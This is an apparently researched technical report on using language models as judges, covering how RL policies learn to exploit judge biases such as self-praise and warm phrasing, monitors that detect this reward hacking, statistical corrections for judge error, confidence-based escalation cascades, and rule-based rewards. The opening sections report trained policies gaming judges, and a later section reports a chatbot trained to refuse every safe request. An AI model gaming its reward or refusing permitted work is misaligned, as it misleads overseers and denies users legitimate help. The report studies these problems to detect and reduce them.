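The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. Once it did, the normal score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

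The model began exploiting features earlier if they already tended to appear in good answers. On the health questions, good and bad answers were about equally likely to contain warm phrases, and the model began exploiting these at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it at step 460. A judge's bias toward a feature common in good answers may therefore be harder to catch, because the feature spreads while answers are still improving.

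Wang and colleagues tested a way to detect the problem but not a way to fix it. They used an AI agent that had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the planted bonus. It compared answers from different stages of training to estimate when the exploitation began, with an average error of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A self-congratulatory ending, for example, may look harmless unless it is compared with earlier answers that lack one.

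### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a remedy that hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a policy can't rely on the same trick earning a reward every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the models' answers to questions from separate tests, with Claude's score as the gold standard. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

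Every score in the table except the peak is an average over steps 400 to 600. "Dropout" means hiding about half of the criteria.

| Policy and task | Peak gold score, no dropout | Later gold score, no dropout | Later gold score, dropout | Proxy–gold gap, no dropout | Proxy–gold gap, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
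| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 43.9 |

Dropout slowed the decline in most of the runs but didn't prevent it. In the largest science run, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without. Knowing when to stop would have helped more than dropout did. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the later average with dropout.

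Some of the medical gains may also be noise. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. They ran dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and the later gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain in the largest science run is harder to explain as noise, though nobody has repeated that run.

Hiding similar criteria together seemed to help further, because a near-copy of a hidden criterion can still reward the same trick. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

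### When the gold standard is another model

In all of these experiments, the gold score came from another model, so a fall in the score might reflect that model's errors rather than a real loss of quality.

Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias can't make the two scores diverge. If the gold judge always marks answers 5 points too low, a true fall from 60 to 50 appears as a fall from 55 to 45, which is still 10 points. This is also why they draw conclusions only from how the gap between the scores changes during training, not from its size at any one time.

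The reply works only if the bias affects early and late answers equally. Suppose true quality falls from 60 to 50 during training, while the share of answers with a confident summary rises from 10% to 90%. If the gold judge gives such answers 15 extra points, its average score rises from 61.5 to 63.5 even though quality fell by 10 points. The 15-point bonus stays the same throughout, but it adds more to the average as confident summaries become more common.

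The error can also go the other way. If the gold judge unfairly penalises a style that the policy is learning, the gold score may fall while quality stays the same. The developer would then stop a run that was doing no harm.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer other evidence that the decline was real. Late in training without dropout, their policies filled answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. A developer can see these signs of poor answers without trusting the gold judge.

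Judges do share errors in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, learned patterns that misled stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the policy trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, against 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus. But it did better on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, scoring 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect the Arena-Hard judge favours some of the same features.

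A panel of models from different companies makes shared errors less likely, but Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule them out. They compared the panel with human experts on answers from GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the panel was on the trained policies' answers. The panel also reversed its preference when the researchers removed the rubric, and no human experts judged those pairs, so it's unclear which preference was right.

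### Fresh human labels

A developer therefore needs people to judge what the policy writes now, because labels collected before training don't cover the answers that training has made common. At regular intervals, the developer should have the current policy answer new prompts and ask people two questions.

Raters can test whether the policy is still improving by comparing its answers with those of the best earlier version, in random order and without knowing which is which. They can test whether the judge is still accurate by checking a random sample of the criteria it has newly marked as met, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues. With 100 criteria per check, the share they reject has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 39% to 65%.

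Having people read some of the highest-scoring answers also helps, because answers that exploit the judge's errors collect there. This can reveal a new trick early, but it doesn't replace the random sample. Experts should check the answers to questions where ordinary raters might fall for the same trick as the judge.

Signals that are cheaper than human checks can show when to do the next human check early. One is a stronger AI judge. In the dropout study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training answer. Another is a detector like the one Wang and colleagues built, which costs about 5 cents per run.

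Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when a policy has stopped improving that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In their four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The proxy score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to tell when a policy had stopped improving. But the new signal depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal harm that the rubric leaves out.

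### A rule for stopping

The developer should set the stopping rule before training starts, because a rising proxy score makes it tempting to continue. Suppose every 100 steps, raters compare 200 pairs of answers from the current policy and the best earlier version. If the current version wins more than half, it becomes the new best. If two versions in a row fail to win more than half, training stops and the developer goes back to the best version.

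If the policy is improving and people prefer its new answers 55% of the time, it has about a 9% chance of failing one check and less than a 1% chance of failing two in a row. If it has got worse and people prefer its new answers 45% of the time, it has about an 87% chance of failing two in a row. Each check takes about 23 hours of work at seven minutes per comparison, which is how long raters needed for long answers to difficult questions.

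The best version will have scored highest partly by luck, so the developer should test it once more on new prompts before releasing it. A limit on KL divergence, based on earlier runs with the same training method, is also worth setting in case the raters miss something.

After stopping, a developer can retrain the judge on the fresh labels and then resume training the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of this process on a controlled benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, though each round improved the policy less than the one before. Restarting each round from the original policy was dependable, while other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Retraining the judge may therefore not repair a policy that has already learned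 to exploit the old one.

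## How can a partly reliable judge still be used?

A developer can often keep using a judge that makes mistakes, but how depends on the use. If the developer only needs an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, they can correct it using the judge's error rates, which people measure on a sample. If the developer acts on each verdict, a corrected average doesn't help because it doesn't show which ones are wrong. The judge should then decide only the cases it is likely to get right and pass on the rest.

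Neither remedy makes a judge safe to train against. Both assume that the judge errs about as often as it did on the labelled sample, and training a policy against the judge changes its error rate.

### Correcting an average score

The correction requires the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of acceptable answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of unacceptable answers it rejects. A developer estimates both from a *calibration set*, a sample that people and the judge have each labelled.

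The judge's reported pass rate includes the acceptable answers it passed and the unacceptable ones it passed by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

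Suppose a judge passes 62% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The true share of acceptable answers is (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.6, or about 53%. As a check, out of 1,000 answers the judge would pass about 480 of the 533 acceptable ones and 140 of the 467 unacceptable ones, which makes 620, or 62%.

With these error rates, the raw score equals the true rate only when the true rate is 75%. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. A model with a true rate of 30% would score 48%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%, so a real difference of 60 points would appear as 36.

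The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Because the formula divides by J, a weak judge magnifies every error in the inputs. If the reported rate is off by 3 points, the corrected rate is off by 5 points when J is 0.6 and by 30 points when J is 0.1.

### The uncertainty of a corrected score

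The corrected score is uncertain because the reported rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources:

variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here r is the reported rate from n answers, t is the corrected rate, se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable answers.

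If the judge in the example graded 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 answers of each kind, the 95% interval around the corrected rate runs from about 43% to 63%. An interval around the raw score runs from 59% to 65%, which looks much more precise but excludes the true rate of 53%. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the raw score happens to be nearly right.

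They also tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six older chatbots beat its opponents. They calibrated the judge on 10% of the votes and tested it on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

A developer with intervals that wide might do better without the judge. If people label 200 random answers and the true rate is 53%, their labels alone give a margin of error of about 7 points. Using the same 200 labels to correct an unlimited number of verdicts from the example judge gives a margin of about 9 points.

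The correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are acceptable. If both are 90%, the correction is better when between about 17% and 83% of the answers are acceptable. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

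### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels to correct the judge's average. In the simplest version, the developer takes the judge's average over all the answers, then subtracts the amount by which the judge's average exceeds people's on a labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 62% of all answers. In a random sample of 200, the judge passes 61% and people pass 53%, a difference of 8 points. The estimated human pass rate for all answers is therefore 62 − 8 = 54%.

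Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a refined version called PPI++, which adds a weight w:

estimate = human rate in sample + w × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow human ones. For the example judge, the best weight is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 53 + 0.63 × 1 = 53.6%. For a judge with a J of 0, the best weight is 0, and the estimate is the human rate. A poor judge therefore does little harm, though it also adds little information. With a good weight and plenty of judge verdicts, 200 human labels would give a margin of error of about 5 points in the example, compared with 7 for the labels alone and 9 for the correction formula.

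The older formula still has the advantage that it can work on a new batch of answers that is better or worse than the calibration set. Suppose 75% of the calibration answers are acceptable, and the example judge also passes 75%. The simple version of prediction-powered inference then makes no correction. If only 50% of the next batch is acceptable, the judge will pass 60%. Prediction-powered inference leaves the estimate at 60%, while the older formula gives the correct figure of 50%. The formula works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both batches.

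### Comparing two models

The judge's error rates may differ between the models it grades. Suppose a second chatbot also has a true rate of 53%, but it writes more fluently, so the judge catches fewer of its bad answers and specificity drops to 0.6. The judge now reports 67%, which makes the second chatbot appear nearly 5 points better than the first, although their true rates are the same.

If the developer corrects the second score with the first chatbot's error rates, the result is (0.667 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 61%. The false lead grows to nearly 8 points because the formula divides it by J, which is 0.6 here.

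Fiedler found the same problem in real data. He used two AI judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions that had known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points. "Shared correction" uses one set of error rates for both models, while PPI++ uses separate labels for each.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw scores | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
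| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind Qwen, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting with separate error rates for each model avoided this confident mistake, but the intervals for the gap were about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap.

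On maths, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Finding no significant difference in the judge's accuracy is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. Using a separate calibration set for each of two models doubles the cost of labelling, but the extra labels are probably worth buying when the models are nearly equal, because even a small remaining bias can determine which one appears to win.

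### Handing over doubtful cases

For single decisions, a developer can use *selective evaluation*, in which the judge decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the judge decides. The developer escalates the other cases to a stronger judge or a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses a cruder trigger for escalation, returning control to the user after repeated blocks.

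Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the threshold so that the judge's disagreement with people stays below a target:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases the judge will face, and have people label them. If there are several labels per case, use the majority.
2. Run the judge on the same cases, and record its verdict and its confidence in each.
3. Set a target, such as at most 10% disagreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
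4. Start with a strict threshold. Count the cases that reach it and the disagreements among them, then calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
5. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as the upper bound stays within the target.
6. Use the last threshold that passed. Accept the judge's verdict on new cases that reach it, and escalate the rest.

The upper bound matters because a low rate of disagreement in a sample may be luck. Suppose 200 cases reach a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is the rate R at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing so few disagreements:

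P(12 or fewer disagreements in 200 cases, if the true rate is R) = 10%

The binomial distribution gives R = 8.8%, so the threshold passes if the target is 10% but fails if it is 8%, even though the observed rate is below both.

The table continues the example with 500 labelled cases and a target of 10%.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
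|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% | Fail |

The developer sets the threshold at 0.90, so the judge decides 200 of the 500 cases, a coverage of 40%. More labels could raise coverage. If twice as many labelled cases reached 0.80 and the judge still disagreed on 8% of them, the bound would fall to 9.6% and the 0.80 threshold would pass too.

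The first threshold shouldn't be too strict, because too few cases may reach it to show that the judge meets the target. If only 20 cases reach it and the judge agrees with people on all of them, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is still 10.9%. A target of 10% needs at least 22 cases without a disagreement, and a target of 1% needs at least 230.

### Measuring a judge's confidence

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the judge for a number, but this works badly. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo how confident it was in its verdicts on AlpacaEval, its answers scored 0.55 at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability the model assigned to each verdict scored 0.64.

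Jung and colleagues reached 0.72 with a method they call *simulated annotators*. They show the judge a few examples of one rater's choices and record the probability it gives to each answer. They repeat this with examples from other raters, usually five in total, and average the probabilities. If the runs favor different answers, the average is close to even and confidence is low. The method also reduced the typical gap between the judge's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 points to about 10.

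The method's name may be misleading, because most of the benefit seems to come from averaging several differently prompted verdicts and only a little from imitating real people. When the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, the score was still 0.71 and the gap was 11 points.

A judge that can call a tie still needs a confidence threshold. On Auto-J, a test set that includes ties, GPT-4 agreed with people only 63.2% of the time when it had to decide every case. Jung and colleagues suspect that the option of a tie was one reason. With selective evaluation, they could guarantee up to 80% agreement on the cases the judges decided.

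### The first results

In the main experiments, Jung and colleagues arranged three judges in a *cascade*. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judged each case first. If its confidence was below a threshold, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low, the case went to GPT-4. The researchers set each threshold using 500 labelled cases, allowed a 10% chance of missing the target, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

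The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts, where the target was 90% agreement with people.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold based on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

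The last two methods had almost the same coverage, but the one without an upper bound missed the target in about half the runs. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the cascade decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions.

The cascade can be expensive because simulated annotators need several calls per case. With five simulated annotators, it cost almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every chatbot case. Using one instead of five brought the cost to about a third less than GPT-4's and reduced coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

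The cases the judges declined to decide were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the judges decided. A developer who sends one of the undecided cases to a single person may get only one side of a real disagreement, so it is better to ask several people or apply a rule they have agreed on beforehand.

### Learned confidence

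Later researchers tried to make a judge's confidence a better predictor of human agreement. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict which verdicts people would agree with. The network uses the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples, and it needed about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset.

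The table shows how often a cascade of three open models met a target of 85% agreement. The researchers allowed a 10% chance of missing the target, so the figures should be at least 90%.

| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 46.9% | 51.6% |

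Learned confidence helped on all four datasets but fell short on two. With a different cascade, which started with Mistral-7B, it fell short on all four.

Jin and colleagues blame such failures on confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The procedure tests strict thresholds first and stops at the first failure, so badly ordered confidence should mainly reduce coverage. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since each run measures agreement on a limited test set, and a judge slightly above the target will sometimes score below it. Whatever the cause, a developer should check the chosen threshold on fresh labelled cases before relying on it.

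### Choosing among many answers

Selective evaluation is harder when a judge picks the best of many answers. The judge divides its confidence among them, so even a clear favourite may get a low probability. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one, which shouldn't happen if confidence tracks agreement. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless.

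The solution has two stages. The judge first ranks the candidates, and the developer keeps a shortlist long enough to include the human favourite at least 90% of the time. To set the length, the developer checks where the judge ranked the human favourite in each labelled case. With 99 labelled cases, a shortlist of three is long enough if the favourite was in the top three in at least 90 of them. The judge then picks its top answer from the shortlist, but only if that answer leads the others by a sufficient margin. If the pick matches the human favourite at least 90% of the time when the favourite is on the shortlist, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

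With ten candidate summaries, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people only 52% of the time when it decided every case. The one-stage method decided 50% of cases and met the 81% agreement target in 72.6% of runs. The two-stage method decided 64% of cases and met the target in 95.8% of runs. This makes the two-stage method useful for best-of-n selection, though it could still select answers that score well because of judge errors that didn't appear in the labelled cases.

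### Confident errors

A judge's high-confidence errors never reach a stronger judge or a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens with JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements in their tests, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra.

JEV judged pairs of answers in both orders and passed the uncertain ones to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold for passing them on, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two new and harder sets, JEV sent on 74% of pairs, and the combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra alone but cost only about a quarter less. Most of the labels in these tests mark which answer is correct, so the results are weaker evidence about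 matters of taste.

Most of JEV's errors were on pairs where its confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.8% on RewardBench and 5.7% on the harder JudgeBench. But on RM-Bench, which varies how elaborately answers are written, the error rate at the same confidence was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was.

Judges can be highly confident yet often wrong when they have to spot made-up claims without a source to check against. Li, Miao and colleagues tested this on 200 general responses. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 agreed 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A developer who tried to set a confidence threshold using labelled cases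 of this kind would find that no threshold worked, but one who reused a threshold of 0.9 from another task would accept many verdicts that were little more accurate than chance.

A stronger judge may not catch the errors a weaker judge makes most confidently. JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 cases where JEV was most confident. They shared about 50 apparent errors, some of which may be mistakes in the labels. To find such errors, people have to check a random sample of the cases the judge accepted.

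### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee from selective evaluation is an average over cases like the labelled ones. It can hold even if the judge does badly on one class of case, just as 90% overall agreement can include 45% agreement on difficult cases. The RM-Bench results show how this could happen. If a developer allows 5% disagreement and most pairs resemble the easier ones in RM-Bench, a threshold of 0.9 could keep overall disagreement within that limit even though it is above 5% on pairs where the worse answer is more elaborate.

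If a judge's accuracy on a particular class of cases matters, that class needs its own labels and threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues estimated the risk that a cascade would lose more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 Astra alone. The risk was about 45% when they set the threshold from the observed results on about 100 labelled cases. Using a cautious bound reduced it to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of task reduced it to below 1%.

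The guarantee can also fail when the material changes. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and using them on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. That is encouraging for a developer who adds a new chatbot, but the conversations came from the same website, so the thresholds might not work for a different topic or language. Cases that look unfamiliar should go to a person even if the judge is confident.

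The guarantee covers only agreement with the people who labelled the cases, who may all make the same mistake. For questions with a checkable answer, the developer should set the threshold using verified answers, so that the upper bound applies to actual errors.

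## What explicit principles can take over where agreement is weak or untested?

When a judge doesn't agree with people's judgements well enough, a developer can write down principles for what counts as a good output, then have a program, a judge or a person apply them. The right kind of principle depends on why agreement is weak.

If people agree with one another but the judge gets the answer wrong, the standard is clear and the question is probably too hard for the judge. The developer can split it into smaller questions. A judge that can't reliably assess whether a refund email is acceptable may still be able to check whether the email states the correct deadline.

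If people disagree about what the rule should be, smaller questions won't settle it. Someone has to choose, and the developer should state who chooses and how, for example by a majority vote of a named panel that records its reasons and sets a date for review. The vote makes the judge's verdicts consistent and gives critics a definite rule to object to, though it doesn't prove the minority wrong. If the choice affects only the user, as answer length usually does, it is better to let the user decide.

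If nobody has tested the judge, the developer needs a cautious default while people label cases. The cautious option is the one whose mistakes do less harm. Suppose wrongly deleting a file does 200 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a deletion. Blocking is better whenever the chance that the deletion is wrong exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. But refusing isn't always cautious. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines may do more harm than one that repeats the package leaflet. People should also label some of the cases that the default blocks, because otherwise the developer will never have evidence for relaxing it.

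### From fixed rules to general principles

The table lists the main forms of principle, from the firmest to the loosest.

| Form | Example | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in code | The answer has at most 200 words | A program measures it | Covers only what a program can measure |
| Fixed prohibition | Never send a password outside the company | A program or judge blocks every case it detects | Also blocks the rare case that deserves an exception |
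| Rule-based reward | A refusal should not be judgmental | A judge answers yes or no, and fitted weights combine the answers | Works only for behaviour that splits into clear statements |
| Rubric for a task | The answer names the correct drug and dose | A judge marks each criterion | Ignores whatever the list leaves out |
| General principle | Choose the less harmful answer | A judge interprets it | Leaves most of the meaning to the judge |

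A developer should usually start with the firmest form of principle that fits, because firmer forms leave less for a judge to get wrong. But a prohibition is only as firm as the method used to detect violations. A program can reliably block every address that isn't on a list, but a ban on leaking secrets requires something that can recognise a secret, which is why the fixed prohibitions in Claude Code's auto mode still rely on a classifier.

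Developers can also combine program checks with rubrics. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem but not the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds rubric criteria to penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that using program checks for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

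### How rule-based rewards work

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn detailed rules into a training signal. The researchers, from OpenAI, had found that human preferences could teach a chatbot unintended behaviour. For example, when ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. Fixing such a mistake can mean relabelling the data.

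Their method works in five steps:

1. Write a policy that sorts requests into those the chatbot should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those it should decline with empathy.
2. Break the desired behaviour into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
3. Have a language model, the grader, read each answer and estimate the probability that each proposition is true. Its prompt includes a few worked examples.
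4. Use the policy to rank different kinds of answer. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer with forbidden content.
5. Fit a weight for each probability, so that the total reward puts answers in the right order.

The total reward adds the rules to the score of an ordinary reward model, which in this case had learned only from preferences about helpfulness:

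total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. For every pair of answers in which A should rank above B, the fitting procedure applies this penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (total for A − total for B))

The penalty is zero once A leads by at least 1 point. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the weights are 1.5 for refusing, −1 for being judgmental and −3 for forbidden content.

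| Answer | Reward model score | Refuses | Judgmental | Forbidden content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.42 |
| Judgmental refusal | 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 2.69 |
| Working malware | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The reward model alone would score the malware highest, because it is the most helpful answer to the request. With the rules added, the polite refusal scores highest. It leads the judgmental refusal by only 0.73, so that pair still has a penalty of 0.27, and further fitting would widen that lead.

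The real system used between 18 and 23 probabilities for each type of response. The researchers fitted the weights in a few minutes on a laptop, using answers that a language model had written to match each rank. They needed human labels for only 518 answers, and used those labels to improve the grader's prompts.

### Rules compared with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three ways of training a chatbot. One used only helpfulness preferences, another added human safety labels, and the third added the rules. Team members then judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

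| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with the rules gave the best balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals, but training on human labels gave the safest chatbot. The combined score counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, so a developer who thinks unsafe answers are much worse might prefer the human labels. The safety gap also appeared on 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of real conversations. By the researchers' automatic measure, 99.8% of answers were free of unsafe content after training on human labels, 96.0% after training with the rules and 69.3% after training on helpfulness alone.

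Part of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the human data. Their first attempt produced a chatbot that refused every safe request in the evaluation. They had asked raters for a varied set of answers to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts included a needless refusal marked as bad, so the reward model hardly learned to penalise such refusals. The researchers corrected this before the comparison in the table, but better data might have narrowed the gap further. Rules have an advantage here, because a rule against refusing safe requests applies whenever the chatbot refuses one during training, however many examples the raters provided.

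### General principles

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses much looser principles. A language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution, and its choices help train a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of "harmful" to the language model.

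How specific a principle needs to be seems to depend on what the developer wants to control. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained chatbots with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. A general principle is therefore a reasonable fallback for unforeseen cases, but a developer who wants a model to refuse without lecturing should write a rule for that.

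OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known published documents of this kind. They apply to almost any request, so a flaw in one can affect every test and training run that relies on it. Careful drafting doesn't remove all the flaws. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found contradictions and ambiguities in such documents by looking for requests on which different models behaved differently.

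### Writing a rubric for a task

A rubric can be much more specific than a general document because it covers only one task or even one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out four requirements for a good one:

- It draws on expert knowledge, ideally from experts themselves or from answers they would accept.
- It covers several aspects of quality, including common mistakes to avoid.
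- It gives more weight to the criteria that matter most.
- A judge can mark each criterion from the answer and the rubric alone, without specialist knowledge.

A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. One version of the reward was a weighted average:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

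Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and mistakes to avoid 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses the essential fact but does everything else right still gets a respectable-looking score of (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. A developer can prevent this by capping the score of any answer that fails an essential criterion.

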